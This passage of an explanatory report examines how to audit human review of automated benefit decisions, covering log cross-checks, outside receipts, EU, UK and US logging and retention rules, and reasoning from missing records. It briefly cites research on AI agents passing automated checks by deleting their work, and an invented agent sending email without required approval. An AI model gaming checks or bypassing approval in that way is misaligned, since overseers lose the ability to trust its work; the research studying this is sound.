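An auditor who compares the agency's log with the postal list in only one direction will miss some problems. Looking up each letter on the postal list in the agency's log shows that the letter in case 4482 went out although the agency recorded a cancellation, and that the agency has no record of sending the letter in case 4483. Starting from the agency's log shows that the postal company never received the letter in case 4481, so the recipient may not know that the benefit has ended.

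The postal company has no record of what reviewers click, so its list of letters will still match the agency's log if the log replaces a rejection with an approval and lists the letter as sent. Evidence of the refusal has to come from closer to the reviewer. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging system for smart devices in which anyone who interacts with a device gets a receipt for the log entry. An agency could likewise give its reviewers a signed receipt for each rejection and send a copy to, say, a staff representative. The agency could not then drop a refusal from the log without contradicting its own signed receipt. If the agency blamed a reviewer for a wrong decision, the reviewer could also use the receipt to prove they had tried to stop it.

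### Receipts from the receiving service

Receipts can also come from the organisation that receives an instruction. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that use outside services. The service signs a receipt for what it was asked to do and what happened, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log built on a Merkle tree. The owner collects the receipts and compares them with the agent's account. An outside firm that ran the benefits agency's mailing system could issue such a receipt for every notice and cancellation.

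The service can put a false time on a receipt, but it doesn't control when the public log adds the receipt. If somebody steals the service's key, Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt is valid.

Receipts don't guarantee a complete record either. An agent that bypasses the service generates no receipt. The operator of the public log could also leave some receipts out of search results, because a proof that one receipt is in the log doesn't show that the search returned all of them. An owner can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or by having services publish in several logs, but both take more resources.

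Making a log checkable takes little computing. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of work and 467 bytes per receipt, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Dai and colleagues stored 2.78 times as much data in their outside log as in the records it was used to check, though 1.08 times would have been enough. Zhou's system saves each decision before the action goes ahead, which adds about 85 milliseconds. An agency that sends a few hundred letters a day could easily handle these delays and the extra storage. Staff time to investigate mismatches would cost more, and other organisations have to agree to take part. Figuera reports that no services had adopted his scheme by May 2026, and that they have little reason to.

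The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A list of everyone who has lost a benefit is sensitive, and an outside copy could also be stolen. Figuera's encryption hides a receipt's contents, but the public log still shows which service signed it and a code that links all the receipts issued under one authorisation. That may reveal too much if one of the services is a cancer clinic. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields the audit needs, with limits on access and retention. For a letter, a tracking number and a date might be enough.

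A service can also collude with the organisation that hired it by signing a false receipt, so a receipt from a mailing firm that depends on the agency for most of its income is weak evidence. Figuera's main protection is to involve several services in the same action, because a false receipt looks suspicious if none of the others has a matching one.

Two records can also agree on a mistake without any collusion. *Bounded Loops* points out that giving two writers separate control over their records does not make their errors independent. If the agency and the mailing firm both copy case numbers from the same faulty file, their lists will match and both will be wrong. An investigator should find out where each writer gets its information, as well as who pays for it.

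## What do laws and standards require to be recorded and kept?

An auditor can compare two logs only if both were recorded and kept, which depends partly on the law. Some laws require organisations to give a reviewer the power to refuse, others require logs, and a few only forbid destroying existing records. An agency can obey all of these rules and still be unable to show that the reviewer in a particular case could have refused the automated decision.

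### What the EU AI Act requires systems to log

Most of the logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many systems used to decide on public benefits or choose job applicants. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the benefits agency bought its software, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

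According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include reconstructing a disputed decision, although a log kept for monitoring may contain enough information to do so.

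The article lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. They must be able to log at least when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

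Even these fields leave out the verifiers' answers. If one officer confirms a match and the other rejects it, a log with only the minimum fields contains both officers' names but not the rejection.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention the people involved. A deployer must monitor how its system operates, and an agency probably can't do that without knowing how often its reviewers overrule the software. That is a good reason to log what reviewers do, but not an explicit duty to do so. The Act also ties the monitoring to the provider's instructions for use, so what a deployer must monitor depends heavily on those instructions. An agency would do well to log the operator's identity. *ComplianceAtlas* treats this as mandatory, but Article 12 requires it only for biometric identification.

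### A power to refuse, but no record of it

Article 14 is closer to the agency's claim. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide not to use it in a particular situation; disregard, override or reverse its output; and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

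The two articles cover most of what a person needs to be able to refuse an automated decision. The main thing they omit is time, unless "support" includes enough colleagues to share the queue. But neither article requires a record of who had authority at a given time, how many cases were waiting, or whether the stop button worked. An agency that withdrew a reviewer's permission to reject but left that reviewer in charge of the queue would probably breach Article 26, yet the logs the Act requires would not have to show the breach.

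The provider must keep the technical documentation, which includes an assessment of the oversight measures, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The minimum for logs is six months. Years after a disputed decision, the provider may therefore still be able to prove that it designed a reject button, even if nobody has a record of whether the reviewer could use it.

### Six months of logs

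Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, so an agency whose decisions people can appeal for a year would have difficulty justifying only six months. Banks and other financial institutions subject to governance rules under financial services law must keep the logs with the documents that law requires.

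Providers and deployers are only required to keep logs that they control. An agency whose vendor hosts the software should therefore settle in the contract who keeps the logs and how the agency gets them.

The duty also covers only logs that the AI system itself generates. In case 4472, the reviewer's rejection failed because the mailing system never received the cancellation. The mailing system is probably not part of the AI system, so the agency might not breach Article 26 by deleting the only log that shows the notice was sent.

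Regulators can see the logs more easily than the people affected can. According to Osborne Clarke, a competent authority can access the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The Act's 2026 amendments also let bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the regulator that supervises AI products, which can request them from the provider or deployer. A benefit recipient must rely on other law to see the log, mainly the right of access to personal data.

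### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these logging and oversight duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits and hiring
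- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices

If a system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the benefits agency installed its software in 2025 and the design stays much the same, the agency could run it until August 2030 without the logging that Article 12 requires. A private employer with an equally old and unchanged hiring tool would have no deadline to comply.

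### The draft logging standards

The Act leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two of them fit together. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international specification for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that relates logging to the Act. Following a European standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

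Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The draft in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) was open for voting until February 2026. ISO's page of the same title lists the standard as "under publication", in final production steps that can take up to seven weeks. The public abstract describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, but doesn't specify which events. The European standards body CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of June 2027 for the same standard.

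More of the European standard's content is public. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1 that went out for comment in May 2026, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. This would help with checking refusals, because a cancellation that never arrives is such an event. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For somebody who lost a home after losing a benefit, that could take much longer than six months.

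The draft's idea of traceability is less helpful for showing that a reviewer could refuse a decision. The logs must let a competent authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could pass this test even if a manager had forbidden reviewers to reject any of its outputs. The draft's first examples of events include sensor readings, accuracy and security status, and its section on the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification.

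CEN defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, so a log that nobody has altered can still lack integrity if it is inaccurate or incomplete. All of this may change before the planned publication in May 2027.

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

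The need for evidence comes from Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, such as fairness and transparency. Article 24 extends this to the rest of the regulation, including Article 22, which doesn't itself prescribe a log.

An organisation that says a person makes its decisions is usually also claiming that Article 22 doesn't apply to them. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that, according to the EU's data protection regulators, human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The organisation therefore needs some evidence that its reviewers had that authority, but it can choose the form. (Who bears the doubt when the evidence is missing is a separate question.)

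The UK changed its version of these rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22C, an organisation that makes significant decisions without meaningful human involvement must give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance, updated in March 2026, uses "must" for these duties but "should" for the records. Under the guidance, organisations should use a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points or the factors considered at each, and should understand why the system rejected any alternatives.

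The ICO's guidance uses "should" for what the regulator expects rather than what the statute requires, so a UK agency without an audit trail has not necessarily broken the law. But the agency must still explain how it reached a decision, which may be hard without an audit trail.

The most detailed list of records about whether people can refuse is also the least binding. The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026, with a warning that it is not a formal compliance tool. Besides the workload limits and task descriptions mentioned earlier, it asks whether an institution:

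- records and analyses every override
- documents how often operators agree and disagree with one another
- audits a fixed share of its decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample
- reconsiders its oversight procedure whenever it updates the system

The sampling is important because it reaches approvals as well as overrides. The checklist sets no retention period.

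Requiring a record only for overrides can also discourage reviewers from overriding. DLA Piper points out that a reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify the decision more fully than one who agrees. If the agency requires a written reason for every rejection but none for approvals, a reviewer with 69 seconds per case has a good reason to approve. The agency could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

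### State rules in the US

The US has no general federal law of this kind, so the duties vary by state and industry.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. These businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A decision has human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This comes close to defining a reviewer who could refuse, but it doesn't mention how much time the reviewer has. The regulations don't require businesses to keep a corresponding log of each review. Businesses must keep records of consumers' requests and their own responses for at least 24 months, but, as described earlier, those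 records don't have to name the person who decided.

California's employment regulations have stronger retention requirements. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep automated-decision data, including a hiring tool's inputs and outputs, with their other personnel records for four years. If somebody files a discrimination complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the complaint is resolved. The regulations don't require employers to create records, however, so if a manager overrules a tool's score, the employer has to keep a record of the change only if the software saved one.

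Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment before a health insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. An insurer would struggle to defend a 1.2-second review under this standard. But the law doesn't require the insurer to log how long the review took or which documents the director opened, so anyone enforcing it may depend on whatever the insurer's software happens to record.

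### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must record or keep | Is the human's action covered? | Is availability covered? | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider builds in logging; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Not explicitly | The Act requires the power to refuse, but no log of it | At least six months |
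| AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | The same | The verifiers' identities, but not their answers | The same | At least six months |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Provider | No | Only as designed | Ten years from the system's launch |
| GDPR (in force) | Organisation responsible for the data | As far as it needs this to demonstrate compliance | As far as it needs this to demonstrate compliance | None fixed; no longer than necessary |
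| UK GDPR and draft guidance | Organisation responsible for the data | It should record how a person reviewed the decision | The reviewer should have authority; no specific record | None fixed; no longer than necessary |
| Checklist for EU institutions (voluntary) | EU institutions | Yes, every override | Yes, including workload, authority and reaction times | None |
| California privacy regulations (compliance by January 2027) | Businesses | Requests and responses, but not who decided | In the definition of human involvement; no specific log | At least 24 months for requests |
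| California employment regulations (in force) | Employers | If a record of it exists | If a record of it exists | Four years, or until a complaint is resolved |
| Arizona HB 2175 (in force) | No specific recording duty | A medical director must review each denial | The director must exercise independent judgment | None |

None of the rules in the table that set a fixed retention period requires a dated history of reviewers' permissions or the size of their queues. An organisation that wants to prove its reviewers could refuse has to keep these records on its own initiative.

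### When the log disappears before the complaint

Suppose the AI Act's logging rules apply to the benefits agency, and it deletes its logs after exactly six months. Under the GDPR, it has one month to answer a recipient's request for personal data, and can take two more if the request is complex. If the recipient makes a complex request four months after the decision and the agency takes the full three months, the answer would arrive a month after the logs were deleted, and the agency would still have met both time limits.

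The log survives only if somebody suspends its deletion in time:

*retention period > delay before the complaint + time until somebody suspends deletion*

In this example, the agency could save the log by suspending deletion on the day it received the request. A recipient who first learned in month eight that software had made the recommendation would need a longer retention period, because the log would already have been deleted.

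Regulators can face the same problem. The European Parliament and Council gave the European Commission's AI Office the power to fine the organisations it directly supervises, with a five-year limitation period. If an infringement happens once and then stops, a log kept for six months would be missing for the last four and a half of those years. The AI Office can order an organisation to retain data and documents, but the order can only protect what the organisation still has.

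California's employment rules avoid most of this difficulty. A job applicant generally has three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, and the employer has to keep the records for four years. A complaint extends that duty until the case is over.

### The duty not to keep data too long

Keeping every log for decades would solve the recipient's problem but create legal and privacy problems. The GDPR allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and to keep it in identifiable form for no longer than necessary. A benefits log may reveal someone's income, illness or family situation, and it also records how fast each reviewer works.

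The AI Act makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to other laws, "in particular" EU data protection law. The GDPR accepts a legal duty as a reason for keeping data and sets no general time limit, so this exception probably does not permit an organisation to delete logs after a week. The more serious danger is that an organisation could cite data protection to delete logs that might embarrass it, while keeping helpful ones as legal evidence. Setting a written retention schedule before any dispute makes this harder. The organisation should also record what it deleted, when, and under which rule, so that an investigator can tell a routine deletion from a suspicious one.

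The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. Article 18 also lets the person affected ask an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete, if that person needs the data for a legal claim. A benefit recipient can use this right only before the deletion date, and only if they know that a log exists. The agency could state in the letter that ends the benefit that a log exists and when it will be deleted.

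An agency can also keep some records longer than others. The history of permissions, the staff rota, the daily queue sizes and the results of tests on the reject button contain nothing about individual recipients, though some of them identify staff. The agency could keep these for several years, along with a short record of each case that gives its number, the relevant times, the outcome and a code in place of the reviewer's name. Someone outside the reviewers' management could hold the key to the codes. The agency could delete the payslips and bank statements much sooner, once the time for an ordinary appeal had passed.

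Three years after the decision in case 4471, an investigator could still establish from the short record that the reviewer had permission to reject and spent about 69 seconds per case, but could no longer check whether the payslips had been on the screen. The short record would also need a deletion date, because it refers to an identifiable case and so would still be personal data. A sensible starting point for that date is the last day the recipient could bring a claim, plus some time for the agency to learn that a claim has begun.

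## What should be concluded when records are missing or cannot be verified?

Suppose the agency has lost its permissions history for the afternoon of case 4471, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer was allowed to reject anything. An investigator then has three questions to answer:

- *What happened?* Whether the reviewer could have refused is undecidable.
- *Did the agency keep proper records?* If it had a duty to keep the history and lost it through carelessness, it failed in that duty, whatever the reviewer could do that day.
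- *Who bears the doubt?* Somebody has to decide whether the recipient gets the money back, even though nobody can establish the facts.

The answers can differ. An agency may have broken its duty to keep records even if its reviewer was free to refuse the decision, and a recipient may be unable to prove anything even if the agency followed every retention rule. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI agent sends an email that needed a person's prior approval. No approval is on file, but a storage migration has wiped the approvals log for that hour. They call the email's compliance undecidable, report the lost log as a separate failure, and say that reporting a violation would be an error. They leave the third question to their readers.

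### Why losing records cannot reverse a verdict

A claim is supported only if it is true in every history that fits the records, and contradicted only if it is false in all of them. Han uses this definition to prove that removing records can make a verdict undecidable but can never reverse it.

Call the full set of records E and the set of histories that fit it W(E). Now remove some records and call what is left E′. Every history that fitted E also fits E′, because E′ rules out less:

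*W(E) ⊆ W(E′)*

If a claim is true in every history in W(E′), it is therefore true in every history in W(E). So if the smaller set of records, E′, supports or contradicts a claim, the full set, E, would have done the same. If an investigator reaches a firm verdict from incomplete records, the missing ones would not have reversed it.

The proof also shows which losses matter. Han calls a set of records that settles a claim a *witness*. As long as the witness is intact, losing other records does not change the conclusion. For example, if one genuine letter disproves the claim that no notice went out after a rejection, the claim remains disproved even if the agency loses the staff rota.

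There are two conditions. First, at least one possible history must fit the records. If two records contradict each other, Han's method reports a faulty measurement instead of a verdict. Second, the remaining records must be unchanged, and nobody may still treat a damaged log as complete. If the agency deletes one approval but still certifies the approvals log as complete, a properly approved decision will look unapproved. The verdict on it would then reverse, but only because the certificate is false.

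Software that reads audit records often breaks these rules. Han gave a language model 1,536 bundles of records from simulated teams of AI agents. In 768 of them a decisive record was missing, so the correct answer was "unknown", but the model gave a firm verdict on 576. In 138 of 1,152 comparisons, it switched from one firm verdict to the opposite when records were removed. When the prompt explained the three possible verdicts, the model gave unjustified firm verdicts in only 53 of 533 cases and made no such switches. But it returned usable answers for only 78% of the bundles, so the improvement is hard to measure. These results all come from one family of models, but an agency that uses software to summarise its audit files should still test how the software handles files with missing records.

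### When absence is evidence

A missing entry shows that an event did not happen only if the log that should contain it is known to be complete. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, another email also has no approval on file, but the approvals log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved it, so that email did break the policy.

A log can be complete for some periods and not for others. Suppose the agency numbers the entries in its approvals log, and entry 213 is missing between entry 212, made at 10:41, and entry 214, made at 10:43. If the numbering is reliable, any missing approval happened between those two times, so the log can still show that nobody approved a case at 15:00.

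A missing entry can show that an event did not happen only if the log would have recorded it. If the case system discards failed clicks on "reject", a year without recorded failures does not show that the button worked. An agency cannot prove that its own log is complete from the log alone, so it needs outside evidence, such as a matching count from the mailing firm.

### Six kinds of missing record

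Why a record is missing affects what anyone may infer from the gap:

| What happened to the record | What the gap suggests about the decision | What it suggests about record-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made it | Nothing, unless the system always records such events | A failure if a law or the agency's own policy required it |
| The agency lost it by accident | Nothing, if the accident was equally likely to hit any record | A failure if the agency took too little care |
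| The agency deleted it on schedule | Nothing | No failure, if the schedule was lawful and nobody had reason to suspend it |
| Somebody destroyed it on purpose | Possibly that the contents were damaging | A serious failure |
| The agency has it but withholds it | Possibly the same, unless there is a lawful reason such as legal privilege | No failure to keep it, but perhaps a failure to disclose it |
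| It exists, but nobody can verify it | It may be true, but needs support from another record | A failure if the agency had to protect it from tampering |

A calculation shows why a deliberate gap is more informative than an accidental one. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that one reviewer in ten had no usable time to refuse, which is odds of 1 to 9. The missing record changes those odds:

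*new odds = old odds × (chance of losing the record if there was no time ÷ chance of losing it if there was time)*

A disk failure is equally likely to destroy either kind of record, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. But suppose a manager destroyed half of the records that showed too little time and only 5% of the others. A record that showed too little time is then 10 times as likely to be missing, so the odds become 10 to 9, and the chance that this reviewer had too little time rises from 10% to about 53%. These figures are invented, and an investigator would rarely know the real ones. The manager might also have destroyed the file to hide something unrelated, such as a data leak.

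It can be hard to tell which kind of gap it is. The most useful clue is usually whether the deletion came before or after the complaint, which is one reason to keep a list of deletions. The pattern of the gaps also helps. Missing records scattered over a year look like ordinary loss, but if they cluster on the busiest afternoons, that suggests either that somebody removed them or that the logging system fails under load. Even if the cause is innocent, the cases missing from those afternoons are probably worse than the surviving ones.

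An unverifiable record can be stronger evidence against the agency that kept it than in the agency's favor. If the agency could have edited its log, an entry showing that the reviewer had plenty of time is weak evidence, but one showing that the reviewer had no time is stronger because the agency had no obvious reason to invent it.

### 1,000 decisions, 100 of them without records

Incomplete records can still settle some claims about a whole group of decisions. Suppose the agency made 1,000 decisions in a year. In 880 cases, the records show that the reviewer had a usable intervention window, meaning enough time to read the file. In 20 cases, they show that the reviewer did not, and in the remaining 100 the records are missing.

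If none of the missing cases had a usable window, the true share is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. If all of them did, it is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. In general, with *g* good records, *m* missing ones and *n* decisions:

*g/n ≤ true share ≤ (g + m)/n*

Here are three claims the agency might make:

- "At least 85% of cases had a usable window" is supported, because even the lowest possible share is 88%.
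- "At least 95% did" is undecidable. It is true if 70 or more of the missing cases had a usable window, and false otherwise.
- "Every case did" is contradicted by the 20 cases with none.

The agency would probably prefer to leave out the missing cases and report 880 out of 900, or 97.8%. That assumes the missing cases resemble the others, which is reasonable after a random disk failure but not if the gaps fall on the busiest afternoons.

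Recovering some of the missing records may help. Suppose the investigator picks eight of the 100 cases at random, reconstructs them from the mailing firm's records and the reviewers' calendars, and finds a usable window in all eight. If fewer than 70 of the 100 cases had a usable window, the chance of this result would be at most about 4.5%. The investigator could then say with 95% confidence that the 95% claim is true, although the strict verdict would remain undecidable. The investigator must choose the eight cases before anyone knows which are easy to reconstruct. A recipient whose own record is missing would learn very little from the result.

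The range also depends on knowing that there were 1,000 decisions. If the agency could have dropped whole cases from its count, the true share could be below 88%. The total should therefore come from an independent list.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out?

Courts have to decide cases even when the evidence does not settle a disputed fact, and the *burden of proof* determines who loses when that happens. In most civil cases it falls on the person who brings the claim. A benefit recipient who sues would therefore normally lose if the fact cannot be established, although several laws change this.

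In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance applies in lawsuits. If someone sues a *controller* (the organisation responsible for the personal data) for damages, the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The person suing must still prove that they suffered damage and that the breach of the rules caused it.

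The ruling concerned security, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover human review. If it did, an agency that claimed its reviewers were meaningfully involved would have to prove it, and the loss of the permissions history would count against the agency. The missing record might not be enough for a fine, because the court held in another ruling that month that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

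US federal courts consider why a record was lost. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a current or expected lawsuit. It applies if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss.

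The court may impose the most severe sanctions only after a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell a jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against that party. Concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it is called an *adverse inference*. Under this rule, even gross negligence does not justify one. The committee that drafted the rule explained that carelessly lost information might have favoured either side, which is consistent with the calculation for the disk failure.

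If the agency deleted the log in case 4471 on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) would not apply. The recipient might then have no remedy for the missing log, even though only the agency could have kept it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter about withheld evidence. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Someone who sues a manufacturer must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But once they present a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

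This is less useful when a log no longer exists, because the manufacturer has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal". If a log was never made, a separate presumption may help. It applies when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, which, according to the directive's preamble, includes cases where a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. Somebody injured by a car or a medical device could use these rules, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as a lost benefit payment.

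### The English presumption that computers work

When nobody can verify a computer record, criminal courts in England and Wales start by presuming that the computer was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common law presumption, which holds unless somebody produces evidence otherwise. If the agency's log became evidence in a fraud trial against a recipient, the prosecution would not at first have to prove that the logging software worked. The presumption does not fill in missing entries, and working software can still record a false statement that somebody typed in.

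Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low, and says that after a successful challenge the party relying on the record has to prove its reliability, to the criminal standard in a criminal trial. But a defendant needs some evidence of a fault, and that evidence is usually inside the other side's system.

The Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* repeats the criticism that the presumption rests on a false belief that most computer errors are visible to the operator. Case 4472 is a counterexample to that belief, because the reviewer saw "rejected" on the screen and nothing there showed that the cancellation had failed.

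Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in February 2026 to bring the section back. She argued that the current presumption that computers operate properly had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, including the prosecutions in the Post Office scandal.

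In March she proposed a milder amendment that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, who supported them, told the House that he had met the minister and had the impression that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

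Progress on those rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) listed hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer on its agenda for 1 May. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. The committee's powers may also be too narrow. According to its *Minutes* (2026) for June, the members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption, which appears to remain in force for now, is also common law, so new rules might make it easier to challenge without abolishing it.

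The government worries mainly about delay. In a press release, the Ministry of Justice warned that making prosecutors prove that any computer device works correctly could affect how quickly cases finish, and noted that digital evidence is common in rape and other serious sexual offence cases. Arbuthnot replied that criminal courts "have not ground to a halt" in the countries the minister had listed as having stricter rules, including France, Germany and India. India's parliament has since passed a bill on bank records with a condition much like section 69. Hindustan Times' *Case involving bank records?* (2026) reports that the bill requires the system to have worked properly throughout the period, or any malfunction not to have affected the record's accuracy.

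The ministry also wants to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, according to EWI, a body for expert witnesses. The agency's recommendation to end a benefit would presumably count as generated. A log entry showing that somebody clicked "approve" might count as merely recorded, and the presumption would then still apply to many of the records that matter most here.

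A US proposal has a similar gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) drafted a Rule 707 that would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine output, but only if the output would count as expert testimony had it come from a person. A note that somebody clicked a button would not count as expert testimony, so the rule would not cover it. The committee has since postponed the proposal for further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

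### What auditors do about a missing file

Financial auditors report a lack of evidence separately from evidence of a problem. Under the international auditing standards, an auditor who finds serious errors throughout a company's accounts gives an *adverse opinion*, stating that the accounts are wrong. An auditor who could not get enough evidence, and thinks the undetected errors could be just as serious, gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, stating that they have no opinion. If the possible errors are significant but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, accepting the accounts except for that part.

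An auditor's disclaimer resembles an undecidable verdict, but lenders and investors treat it as a serious warning. The gap in the records therefore harms the company, even though the auditor has not accused it of anything.

Auditors are stricter about single files. When they test a control on a sample and an item's paperwork is missing, they first look for another way to check it. If there is none, the international standard on sampling requires them to count the item as a failure of the control. If the 1,000 decisions were an auditor's sample and the control required a usable window in every case, the auditor would count 120 failures (12%), although the records show only 20.

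This works for auditors because they are deciding whether to rely on the control, and a control that leaves no evidence is little use to them. They do not claim that all 120 reviewers lacked the time to refuse. The sampling rule is still a respectable precedent for treating a missing record as a failure.

### No record, no refusal pathway?

Some people would go further and presume that nobody could have refused a decision whenever the organisation cannot produce a record showing that someone could. This is a defensible way to decide who bears the doubt, because any more lenient rule rewards organisations for losing records that would count against them. It does not establish what actually happened, since a reviewer may have had the power to reject a recommendation even if the record of it is lost.

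The 1,000 decisions show how. The table gives the share of cases with a usable window under three ways of counting:

| What the agency does | Ignore missing records | Report the range | Count missing records as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.8% | 88% to 98% | 88% |
| Deletes the 20 bad records | 100% | 88% to 100% | 88% |
| Invents good records for the 100 missing cases | 98% | 98% | 98% |

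The agency could raise its score to 100% under the first method by deleting 20 records. Deletion would help it even under the second method, which is the most accurate, because the claim that every case had a usable window would go from contradicted to undecidable. Han's proof rules out a reversal, but "undecidable" may be good enough for an agency accused of something. The third method is the only one under which the agency gains nothing by deleting records.

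Software has the same problem. *Bounded Loops*, a paper on automatic checks of AI agents' work, describes checks that pass when the thing they should examine is missing, so an agent can pass by deleting its work. The paper reports 47 such checks in code that had already been reviewed and released. Its remedy is to treat "there was nothing to check" as a fault in the work, which is close to treating a missing record as a failure. But a mistaken failure does little harm in software, because the check can usually send the work back for another attempt, whereas nobody can repeat the afternoon of case 4471.

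The rule can penalize an agency for losing records by accident. If a flood destroys an office's records, recipients could win cases that reviewers had decided carefully. But the agency could have kept a copy elsewhere, while the recipient could do nothing to protect the records. The agency can also absorb some undeserved payments more easily than a recipient can absorb a wrongful loss of income. I think these reasons justify restoring a benefit, but not disciplining a manager for preventing refusals, which requires evidence of what the manager did.

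The same reply explains why the rule should apply only to whoever controlled the records. People who used Capture, an older Post Office accounting program, are now trying to overturn convictions from the 1990s. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, quotes Arbuthnot as saying that nobody can expect them to have kept documents for over 25 years. Likewise, a recipient who asked by phone for a human decision should not lose because they have no record of the call.

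A more difficult objection is that the rule encourages people to invent records, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose a missing record costs the agency an amount *L*. If it fabricates one, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability *q*. It then pays *L* plus a penalty *P*. Fabrication is cheaper on average when:

*q(L + P) < L, or q < L/(L + P)*

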